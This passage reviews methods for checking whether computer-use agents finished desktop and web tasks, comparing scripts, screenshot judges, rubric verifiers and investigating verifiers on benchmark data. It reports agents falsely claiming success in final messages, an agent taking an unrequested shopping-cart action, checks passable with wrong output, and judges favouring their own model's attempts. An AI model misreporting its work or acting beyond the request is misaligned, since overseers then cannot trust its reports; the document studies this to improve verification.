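Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one criterion that their checkers couldn't fully verify. In their example from Draw.io, a diagram editor, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes, their labels and a connector, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the two boxes the user meant. Other criteria depended on alignment or layout, which the file only partly records.

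The benchmark and all reported results exclude these 17 tasks. This keeps the scoring consistent, but an agent's score then provides little evidence of how well it does work whose quality depends on how it looks. Such work is probably more common than the 17 exclusions suggest, since the pipeline was already selecting tasks whose outcomes a program could inspect.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) keeps such tasks and uses models for part of the scoring. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and include image, audio and video editing. The tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each, and programs check the final state wherever they can. Models answer yes-or-no questions to judge the rest, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or an email suits its context. The benchmark includes a question only after it has been tested on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar.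 These judgments account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half the score for any single task.

Programs can check some visual results by measuring the image. OSWorld has functions that test whether a picture has become darker while its structure stayed similar, or whether a text box is on the left. This works when the user asked for something measurable. A program can check "make it a bit darker" by comparing brightness, but it is hard to find a number for "make it look natural".

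A check can miss errors even when the outcome is entirely in the file. One OpenComputer task asks the agent to arrange a short piano piece for four instruments in the notation program MuseScore. One of the checks requires at least 52 notes, the exact number in a correct arrangement: 16 each for piano, violin and cello, and 4 for viola. An arrangement with 52 wrong notes would pass that check, so another check would have to read the pitches. *OSWorld 2.0* gives a similar example, in which the user wants the shortest walking route but the program checks only the places along the way, so a driving route gets credit.

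### The price of a script and the need for access

Writing checks by hand takes a lot of time. Xie and colleagues estimate that graduate students spent about two hours writing and examining the evaluation for each OSWorld task, or roughly 740 hours for the 369 tasks. Preparing the starting state took about another hour per task. Including the search for tasks and the double-checking, the benchmark took nine people about 1,800 hours. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, later addressed more than 300 issues for the 2025 OSWorld-Verified release.

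Language models can now write and test the scripts that check whether an agent completed a task. *ScaleCUA*, a July 2026 paper from Tsinghua University and Z.AI that is separate from the 2025 data-gathering project of the same name, describes a system that uses three models. One proposes a task and writes the script, a second reviews both, and a third tries the task on a running machine to see whether the script scores the result correctly. Each accepted task costs between $0.93 and $1.01 and takes less than four minutes to produce.

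However, the 94.5% figure measures how many scripts ran, not how many gave the right verdict. When experts reviewed 160 attempts, they agreed with the scripts on 82.5%. On the 100 attempts in OSWorld's applications, agreement was 78%, with 9 false positives and 13 false negatives. The experts counted 82 of those 100 attempts as successes, so accepting every attempt would have matched their verdicts more often than the scripts did. The scripts accepted half of the 18 failed attempts, and their balanced accuracy comes to about 67%.

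Eighteen failures is a small sample, and the same system did much better on scientific software, with 90% agreement. Models also wrote OpenComputer's checkers, which matched human reviewers on 94% of tasks after testing and repair. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so we can't compare the figures directly. Still, a verifier shared by all of an application's tasks is probably worth testing more thoroughly than a script that serves only one.

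A checking script still needs access to the machine, and some of that access has to be in place before the agent starts. Someone must open Chrome's debugging port, install the VS Code extension and know where each program keeps its data. This influences which software researchers test. Xie and colleagues built most of OSWorld on Linux and open-source programs partly because their interfaces are easier to reach. For *OSWorld 2.0*, the developers set up 31 websites of their own, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank, which store their state in a form that the evaluator can read. A company whose agent files claims on an insurer's real website can't control how that site stores its state. Unless the insurer offers a way to look up the claim, the company may have only a screen recording to check.

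## The case for judging from screenshots

Screenshots are available for every application that a computer-use agent can operate, even one with no accessibility tree, readable files or debugging port. A screenshot judge needs no access to the machine and no task-specific script, so it can assess a new task as soon as someone writes the instruction. For example, a company that has only a recording of its agent filing a claim on an insurer's website can use a vision-language model to decide from the screenshots whether the claim went through.

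A judge that uses screenshots can also work on old recordings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that many collections of recorded attempts have no live machine left to inspect, so a program that checks files can't be used on them. People could review the recordings instead, but labelling about 1,000 attempts for that study took roughly 800 hours.

Screenshots also show roughly what a user would look at. Someone who asks for a tidy slide or a more natural-looking photograph will probably judge the result by eye. A model can try to do the same, even on tasks that Wei and colleagues had to exclude, such as the Draw.io diagram.

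A judge may even correct a faulty script's verdict. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a test in which a judge built on Codex assessed about 1,000 recorded attempts. Where the judge disagreed with a rule-based check, people reviewed the attempt blind and sided with the judge more often than with the rule.

Screenshots only need to show enough to judge most tasks, provided the judging model finds and reads the relevant details. Researchers have tried giving the model anything from a single image to the whole recording.

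### The final screenshot

The simplest design gives the judge only the instruction and the last screenshot. That is probably enough if the task was to switch a Mac to dark mode.

In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested this design on 42 built-in macOS applications. They wrote 30 tasks for each application, or 1,260 tasks, ranging from opening Calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps and opening the first result. Three agents attempted the tasks. Five vision-language models then received the instruction and the final screenshot, and each answered "done" or "not done" with a short reason. The table shows how often their answers matched human labels.

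| Judge | OpenAI Operator | Claude Computer Use | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68% | 66% | 70% |
| InternVL 2-8B | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 56% | 61% | 52% |

The best score, 73%, is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts succeeded. If only 27% did, a judge could score 73% by answering "not done" every time. Sumyk and Kosovan report accuracy without precision, recall or balanced accuracy, so the table doesn't show how often the judges marked failed attempts as done.

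The study appeared in November 2025, but its judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do much better. But the tasks were probably easier to judge than ordinary desktop work. They avoided private data and outside set-up, such as importing files, and many of their results would be visible on the last screen.

Sumyk and Kosovan also used the verdicts to help the agents. When the verdict was "not done", the agent received the reason and tried once more from where it had stopped. Success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 51%. The largest gain was 61%, and weaker agents tended to benefit most.

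The gain was measured against the first attempt, so some of it may come from having a second try. A fairer test would also include agents that are told to check their work and continue, without a judge's reasons. Still, even an unreliable judge can be useful. If it wrongly accepts a failure, the user is no worse off than without a judge. If it wrongly rejects a success, the agent may only waste a few steps, though it could also undo correct work.

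Final-screen judges can select training data too. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training examples for agents, used a model to compare each attempt's final screen with a description of the task. People then reviewed 100 attempts that had passed this filter and agreed with the model on 87. The filter's estimated precision is therefore 87% (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%), but the review doesn't show how many good attempts the filter rejected.

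### More of the recording

The last screen often omits something the judge needs. An agent might set a price filter, open a product page and stop, so only an earlier screenshot shows the filter.

*WebVoyager* (2024), a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites, measured how much the earlier screenshots help a judge. It gave GPT-4V the instruction, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, then compared GPT-4V's verdicts with human labels on 300 tasks.

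| Screenshots shown | Attempts accepted | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

With more screenshots, the judge accepted more attempts and agreed with people more often, so the single-screenshot judge had probably been rejecting successes whose evidence appeared earlier. The kappa of 0.70 was about the same as the agreement among the human annotators before they discussed their labels. But the agents could take at most 15 steps, so even a full recording was short.

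The same study found signs that judges favour their own model. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each ran the agent and judged all three sets of attempts, and each gave its own attempts the highest success rate. Claude 3 Opus gave its own attempts 61.6% and the other two sets about 55%, while both GPT judges ranked Claude's attempts last.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, studied longer attempts, using 300 tasks on 136 websites. OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots for one task. A judge that receives them all may miss the few that matter, while a judge that receives only the last one never sees them. Their solution, WebJudge, works in three steps:

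1. A model lists the key points in the instruction, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
3. It gives a verdict based on the instruction, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final message. Xue and colleagues found that agents often made false statements in this message, which led WebVoyager's judge to accept failed attempts. They compared the verdicts of three judge designs with human labels on attempts by up to six agents.

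| Design | What the judge sees | Agreement, GPT-4o | Agreement, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot and actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots and the agent's answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Giving a judge more material can make it less accurate if it can't find the relevant parts or accepts the agent's account as true. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even on 80-step attempts, while agreement for the other two designs had fallen sharply by that length. All three designs agreed with people more often than a judge that rejected every attempt, which would have agreed about 61% of the time because the agents succeeded in about 39% of attempts on average, by the human labels.

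Rating every screenshot is expensive because each needs its own call to a model. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do this step, which left two calls to a larger model for each attempt. The verdicts agreed with people's 87.0% of the time.

### Writing the rubric first

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate system that Microsoft Research and Browserbase developed for web tasks. Like WebJudge, it selects relevant screenshots, but it does so separately for each requirement of the task.

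Verification begins with a rubric, a list of criteria with points assigned to each. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, before the verifier looks at the attempt. In early versions, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that fit what the agent had done.

Rosset and colleagues found that about half of their improvement in agreement with people came from better rubrics. One common fault was requiring things the user hadn't asked for. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. The first rubric also required ticket information and links to the event and songs. A largely correct attempt failed under that rubric with 5 points out of 9, but passed under a better one with 5 out of 6.

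Another fault was punishing one mistake several times. An agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and look up that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. The improved rubric takes points off for choosing the wrong person but gives credit for looking up his net worth correctly. The final verdict is still failure, because the user gets the wrong answer.

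Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. The verifier leaves out those whose conditions aren't met and calculates a process score from the rest:

```
process score = Σ earned points / Σ maximum points
(both sums cover only the criteria that apply)
```

For example, a user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for finding out whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have counted and the score would have been 9/9.

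### Matching screenshots to criteria

The Universal Verifier first scores the rubric using only the agent's actions and text. A model then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, which produces a relevance matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.

In one example, the agent had to find a face wash that GQ or Men's Health recommended and buy it on Amazon. Screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, and screenshot 13 scored the reverse. For each criterion, the verifier keeps a limited number of the highest-rated screenshots. It breaks ties in favor of later screenshots because they are more likely to show the current state.

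A model extracts the evidence from these screenshots, works out which conditional criteria apply, and checks whether the rubric's assumptions fit what happened. It then scores the agent's work against the rubric again. If the screenshots contradict the agent's account, the model goes by the screenshots. In one case, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

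Next, the verifier makes a separate pass over the recording to check for unrequested actions that have lasting effects, because a rubric can't list every such mistake in advance. For example, one user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart.

Finally, a model judges the outcome, separately from the process score, by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything correctly until a login page blocks it, and then reports the problem, can get full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure.

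The whole procedure took 65 model calls for an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although many of the calls could run at the same time.

### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which contains two sets of attempts by a small agent called Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106. Each cell in the table gives the result for the 140 attempts first, then the result for the 106. The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that the verifier rejected.

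| Verifier and model | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

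The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failure, but it rejected almost a third of the successes, so it is better suited to choosing training examples than to scoring a benchmark.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, because the older verifiers still did worse when they used GPT-5.2. Their other tests suggest that the design and the model both matter. With GPT-4o throughout, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53 on the 140 attempts, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager with the same model. But its false positive rate was 36%, so the design alone didn't prevent it from accepting failures.

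The human labels are a more serious problem. The in-house experts followed guidelines based on the same principles as the verifier, and Rosset and colleagues used the experts' labels while developing it. The outside annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's verdict, then read its verdict and reasons and could change their minds. The second set of results in the table uses their final labels.

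The Universal Verifier's kappa against the annotators' original labels was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the attempts they had called successes. After reading its reasoning, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. The verifier's kappa against the revised labels was 0.63, and its false negative rate fell to 35%. (The table's figures differ slightly because they are averages of three runs.)

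Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's answer for the cheapest certified Porsche 911, then noticed a cheaper one in the search results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the older verifiers' output could not have influenced the annotators in this way.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is true of the labels that annotators revised after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Before they saw the verdicts, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, while the verifier's kappa with them was 0.39. The verifier may be better than a hurried reviewer at spotting errors, but this experiment can't show how much of the extra agreement came from annotators correcting mistakes and how much came from the verdicts swaying them.

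### From websites to desktop programs

All the evidence for WebVoyager's judge, WebJudge and the Universal Verifier so far comes from web tasks, but much of the method should still work on the desktop. For the budget spreadsheet, a rubric could have one criterion for the value in B7 and another for saving the file. The judge would have to look for evidence of the save, such as LibreOffice's red icon disappearing. A check for side effects could catch an agent that also changed B8.

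But a rubric doesn't help if no screenshot contains the evidence. Many of the web tasks involve finding information, and a judge can compare the agent's answer with the pages it visited. Websites also tend to show a message confirming an order or booking, while desktop programs often save a file without showing one.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, offers more direct evidence. It contains 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks by seven agents, and human annotators labelled 139 as successes and 133 as failures. Because the two groups are almost equal, accuracy is a fair measure. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, was 82.0% accurate with one prompt and 80.1% with another.

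With the first prompt, the judge had to describe every screenshot and decide whether the final state met the instruction. It accepted 92.8% of the successes, but also 29.3% of the failures. With the second prompt, it also had to identify unnecessary steps, the first error and what the agent should have done instead. It accepted 77.0% of the successes and 16.5% of the failures. The second prompt made the judge stricter but not more accurate, perhaps because looking for faults led it to reject attempts that were untidy but successful.

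The team also combined three judges and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. By our calculation from the published rates, the judges agreed on 178 of the 272 attempts and were right on 163 of those, or 92%. The other 94 attempts received no verdict. This may be acceptable when there are plenty of recordings to choose from, but a benchmark has to score every attempt.

The team's analysis of 53 mistakes by GLM-4.5V gives some support to judging from screenshots. Only one mistake was due to missing evidence. An agent had compressed an image to under 600 KB in GIMP, but the screen never showed the file size. Most of the others were errors of reasoning or perception. For example, the judge failed to notice that an agent had left the last few characters of a line without strike-through. Better models could avoid mistakes like these without any new source of evidence.

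However, this count includes only mistakes that could be identified from the human labels. If the annotators relied on the same recordings as the judge, they may have missed some of the same hidden failures. The attempts were also short, with fewer than 25 steps, whereas judges in *AgentHorizon* (2026) receive up to 300 screenshots. GLM-4.5V is no longer a leading model, but Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 models and found that newer judges are still biased towards accepting failures.

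### Judging from a video

The designs above mostly use general-purpose models, but *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExeVRM, a model trained to judge recordings. ExeVRM receives only the instruction and a video, without the agent's actions or reasoning, so it can judge agents that keep very different kinds of logs.

The video consists of one screenshot per step, played at one frame per second, so it can still miss brief changes.

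Song and colleagues collected about 53,000 examples. Roughly 23,000 were attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks, which the benchmark's scripts labeled. The rest came from the ScaleCUA data-gathering project and AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations. Nearly all recordings from these two sources showed successful work, so the training data had too few failures.

GPT-5.2 created the failed examples by looking at a successful recording and writing a different instruction that would make sense on the same screen. For instance, a recording of someone making a heading bold could become a failed attempt to make it italic. GPT-5.2 also gave a reason for the mismatch and identified the step where it became clear. People checked these examples before training.

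Long recordings at high resolution use a lot of memory, so the system discards repetitive parts of the image. It divides each frame into small patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and uses two methods to remove patches. One groups neighbouring patches that look alike and removes any group of more than 40 patches, such as a plain background. The other compares each patch with the last distinct patch at the same position and removes it if the two are almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.9999). This second method would remove an unchanged toolbar after the first frame but keep a cell whose value changed.

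The test set has 789 examples, about half of them successes. The table shows accuracy on the desktop portions.

| Judge | Ubuntu, agents | Ubuntu, people | macOS and Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM 8B | 82.5% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 85.1% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 71.4% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

With Android included, ExeVRM scored 84.7% overall, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. This is a strong result for a small model that an organization could run on its own hardware. But its lead on the desktop comes from human demonstrations, where the failures are recordings of correct work paired with the wrong instruction, and ExeVRM had trained on many such examples. On attempts by real agents, it only matched GPT-5.2 and did slightly worse than Seed-2.0 Pro. That part of the test covers just ten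 OSWorld tasks, with many attempts at each.

Song and colleagues report a much larger advantage over older ways of using screenshots. On macOS and Windows, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 68.0% with the final screenshot and 78.2% with the first and last. With every frame at low resolution, it scored 51.0% or 63.5%, depending on the prompt. ExeVRM scored 89.0%, but it was the only one with special training.

The results also seem to come from tests with different shares of successful attempts. That share, which can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, is about 75% for the older methods but only 50% for ExeVRM. Accepting every attempt would give about 75% accuracy in the older methods' test. The comparison therefore can't show how much video itself helps.

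A test of resolution is more informative because both versions received the same kind of training. Increasing the frame height from 360 to 720 pixels, with repetitive patches removed, raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. The share of successes that the judge accepted rose from 80.5% to 87.7%, which suggests that small details often mattered.

ExeVRM still has trouble with long attempts that involve trial and error. If an agent clicks several wrong cells before finding the right one, the model may mark the attempt as a failure even if the final spreadsheet is correct. Without the action log, the judge also couldn't detect that the agent had pressed Ctrl+S in the budget task unless the screen visibly changed.

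## The case for a verifier that looks for its own evidence

A state checker inspects only what its developer specified and a screenshot judge only what was recorded, so either can miss the fact that determines whether the agent succeeded. People who favour an investigating verifier want it to work more like a human reviewer at the machine, who would look at the spreadsheet, open the saved file and then check whatever was still unclear.

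This approach is most useful when nobody has prepared a check in advance. If a company's agent files insurance claims, for example, the company may be able to log in after the agent stops and look for the claim on the account page. This needs no special script and gives better evidence than a recording that ends at the Submit button.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that checking a task is often easier than doing it. An agent that buys a book has to search, order and pay, while a verifier only has to open the order page. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of OSWorld's tasks as an agent and, as a verifier, judged 83.1% of those attempts correctly. The two figures aren't really comparable, because a verifier that accepted every attempt would have been right 55.9% of the time.

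### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

VeriCUA (Sun et al., October 2026) starts after the agent has stopped. On a live machine, it first identifies which applications are present, where they keep their data and how their databases are organized. When given a recording, it first looks through the steps, the screenshots and any accessibility trees.

The verifier then writes a rubric. Unlike the Universal Verifier, it does this after looking around, so it risks choosing criteria that fit the attempt. To limit this risk, every hard requirement, meaning one the agent must meet to succeed, has to follow from the instruction. The verifier uses the context only to interpret the instruction and locate evidence. For example, if the user asks for a saved note, the agent must write the text and save it, but the folder where the application usually keeps notes is only a place to look.

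For each hard requirement, the online version tries to write two checks that look in different places. A check consists of some read operations, such as opening a file, querying a database or taking a screenshot, and a condition that the results must satisfy. Code tests simple conditions, and a model answers questions of meaning. Fixed rules then give each requirement a status. One supporting read of stored data makes it "met", and two separate checks that contradict it make it "unmet". Otherwise it stays "unknown". The verdict follows from the statuses:

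```
success   every hard requirement is met
failure   at least one hard requirement is unmet
abstain   otherwise
```

In the budget task, the hard requirements would be that B7 contains 450 and that the saved file includes the change. If the agent never saved, the verifier would read budget.xlsx and find 400, which contradicts the second requirement. A file modification time earlier than the attempt would also contradict it. The verdict is failure because the second requirement is unmet.

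Requiring two contradictions protects successful attempts from being rejected when one check looks in the wrong place, as the darktable checker did when it queried the wrong database. But it also means a single misleading confirmation can let a failed attempt pass.

### Treating the agent's claims as leads

Sun and colleagues divide evidence into two classes. Attested evidence, such as a file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action, shows the state of the task. Asserted evidence shows what the agent intended or claimed, and includes its closing message, its action log and any screenshot from just before the action in question. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but never to mark a requirement as met. If the log shows Ctrl+S, for example, the verifier has a reason to open the file and check that the work was saved.

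This rule exists because the claim comes from the agent being tested, and an agent that misread the screen will probably repeat the mistake in its report. The exception is a task whose result is an answer, where the verifier has to examine the agent's message itself.

The harness, not the model, classifies each piece of evidence, using its record of which tool produced it. It also rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier never ran. The model can still misread the result of a real check.

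In one published case, the user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A screenshot judge and a generated script both accepted the attempt. VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the attempt. Across three benchmarks with live machines, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion claims, more than either of the other verifiers.

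### Results on live machines

Two of those benchmarks, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, use desktop software. Sun and colleagues ran all three verifiers on Gemini 3 Flash and used each benchmark's own checker as the reference. In the table, an abstention counts as a rejection.

| | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OSWorld** (361 attempts) | | | |
| False positive rate | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
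| Successes accepted | 75.0% | 78.1% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Attempts given a verdict | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| **ScienceBoard** (169 attempts) | | | |
| False positive rate | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| Successes accepted | 60.0% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| Attempts given a verdict | 100% | 100% | 70% |

VeriCUA roughly halved the false positive rate on OSWorld and cut it by three quarters on ScienceBoard. Some of that reduction comes from abstaining, since an attempt without a verdict can't be a false positive. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted about 17% of the failed attempts it did judge. That is still lower than the other two rates, although those attempts may have been easier to judge.

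The rates also imply that VeriCUA's rejections on OSWorld were very reliable, since only 4 of the roughly 140 attempts it rejected outright were successes. Its acceptances were less reliable. Of the 142 attempts it accepted, 28 were failures, though Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of those to mistakes in OSWorld's own checks.

VeriCUA's advantage over the generated script is smaller in balanced accuracy. It scores about 79% on OSWorld, compared with 76% for the script, and 77% on ScienceBoard, compared with 75%. VeriCUA therefore differs from the script mainly by producing fewer false positives but missing more successes.

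The baselines were also rather weak. The screenshot judge received only the final screenshot, and the script ran once, without the testing and repair that Wei and colleagues gave their checkers. Nobody has yet compared VeriCUA with a well-tested checker on the same desktop tasks.

### What code and accessibility trees add

Sun and colleagues tested how much the code checks mattered by removing them and leaving only inspection of the interface. They used 74 attempts, 33 of them successful, from the phone benchmark AndroidWorld.

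| | Interface only | Interface and code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts given a verdict | 45% | 82% |
| Successes accepted | 19 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
| Failures accepted | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

Reading data through code let the verifier decide far more cases without accepting any more failed attempts as successes. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an application's stored data. But the verifier had full administrator access to the phone, and a desktop verifier without permission to read files would lose much of this benefit.

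Visual evidence also helped. On another set of phone attempts, Sun and colleagues combined several passes of the verifier, which relied mostly on code and structured data. Adding one pass that could look at images raised both the agreement with the reference labels and the share of attempts with a verdict to 87%, which was a bigger improvement than another pass like the existing ones would have brought.

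The comparison of screenshots with accessibility trees used recordings of web tasks. When the investigation of a recording is inconclusive, VeriCUA falls back on a quick judgment that a model made from the recording beforehand, instead of abstaining.

| Input | Accuracy | Settled by the investigation | Tokens per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
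| Trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

With screenshots alone, two thirds of the verdicts came from the quick judgment. Adding trees let the investigation settle most cases, but the verdicts were no more accurate. With trees alone, the investigation settled the most cases and made the most mistakes, so a verifier that settles more cases is not necessarily more accurate. Desktop programs often supply worse trees than browsers do, so the trade-off may well be worse there.

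### Results on recordings

When judging a recording, VeriCUA can search the action log, open individual screenshots, enlarge parts of them and extract text. It makes up to three passes. In each, it first looks for evidence that the agent met the requirements, then works backwards looking for evidence that it didn't.

One long desktop recording ended with a finished export, and all the other judges accepted it. VeriCUA opened a frame showing a preview of the result and found the text at the top when it should have been in the centre. The other judges had missed this evidence, which VeriCUA got from the recording without needing a file or a live machine.

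On OSWorld recordings, VeriCUA was 86.3% accurate, and the best of three other judges was 83.4% accurate. Its lead was larger on the 284 hard cases in OSReward, a collection of recordings with human labels, where it scored 70.4% and the next best judge scored 65.7%. More computing alone doesn't explain VeriCUA's lead. Running the simplest judge ten times raised its score on the hard cases from 57.4% to 58.5%, while VeriCUA still scored 68.7% on a restricted budget.

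In the same paper, VeriCUA compares less favorably with OSReward's own judge, which reads the last five screenshots in a single call. With Gemini 3 Flash, OSReward's judge scored 87.0% on the full set of 1,019 recordings and VeriCUA scored 87.2%, but the simpler judge had higher balanced accuracy, 88.2% to 86.3%. On the hard cases, OSReward's judge with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, almost as much as VeriCUA with the weaker Gemini model. So investigation seems to help mainly on difficult recordings, and a stronger model can provide much of the same improvement. Investigation and a stronger model can also be combined, and VeriCUA's score on the hard cases rose to 73.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

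### A verifier that operates the interface

VeriCUA's tools are read-only. VAGEN, the verifier Cui and colleagues released in February 2026, can also use the mouse and keyboard, so it can open a menu or settings window to see what is inside.

Before it starts, a model condenses the recording into one sentence per step. The sentence describes what was on the screen and what the agent did, and it leaves out the agent's plans. VAGEN then works through three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

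1. It judges from the summary and the final screenshot.
2. It opens earlier screenshots that might show what happened.
3. It inspects the machine with shell commands, Python code or the interface itself.

Cui and colleagues illustrate this with an Ubuntu user who wants to turn on Do Not Disturb. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. VAGEN couldn't tell from the screenshots before and after the click whether the switch had moved. It then took a new screenshot, which showed a software update notification that Do Not Disturb should have hidden. After opening the wrong menu and pressing Escape, VAGEN found the right panel and saw that the switch was still off. It confirmed this with shell commands and rejected the attempt with high confidence.

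In the main test, VAGEN judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 OSWorld tasks. All the verifiers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two reviewers had corrected the benchmark's labels where its scripts wrongly rejected an attempt.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| ProRe, an earlier verifier that also probes the machine | 87.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
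| VAGEN | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

These figures imply that VAGEN accepted roughly one failure in nine, while the screenshot judge accepted about one in four. VAGEN also recognized more of the successes, so unlike VeriCUA's, its lower false-positive rate didn't come with lower recall. Measured against the scripts' uncorrected labels, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1%, and its lead over ProRe shrank from 5.6 points to 2.9.

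Better verdicts also produced a better agent when Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small agent, with different verifiers supplying the reward. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe.

When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's ability to operate the interface, its accuracy against the scripts' labels fell from 83.1% to 79.4%. Removing the shell and Python lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, though the verifier then needed more steps and screenshots. This looks like the opposite of the phone experiment, where code made most of the difference. The results probably differ because VeriCUA can look at the current screen but can't navigate to another one. A verifier that can open the settings window has less need to know where the setting is stored on disk.

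### Near misses in long desktop recordings

*AgentHorizon*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether judges can find decisive evidence in long recordings. Professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out each one on Windows, macOS or Linux. Each recording counts as a success when shown with its own instruction, and as a failure that looks like competent, finished work when shown with the other instruction from the pair.

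After review, the benchmark has 1,373 items, with 523 successes and 850 failures. They come from 166 hours of recordings in 112 applications, and the median item has 121 steps. In one failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it as requested. In another, a project update goes to a channel for the entire staff, although the user didn't ask for that.

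On such items, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than chance.

Eleven models judged the recordings. Some used coding tools to search the action log and open screenshots they chose, and some received the entire recording at once. The table shows results on the 528 hardest items for the three models that best illustrate the difference.

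| Model | Method | Balanced accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole recording | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole recording | 77.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole recording | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

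GPT-5.5 with tools had the best score. It judged both successes and failures more accurately when it could choose what to look at. With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B became slightly better at rejecting failures, but it also began to reject a lot of valid work. Gemini hardly changed overall.

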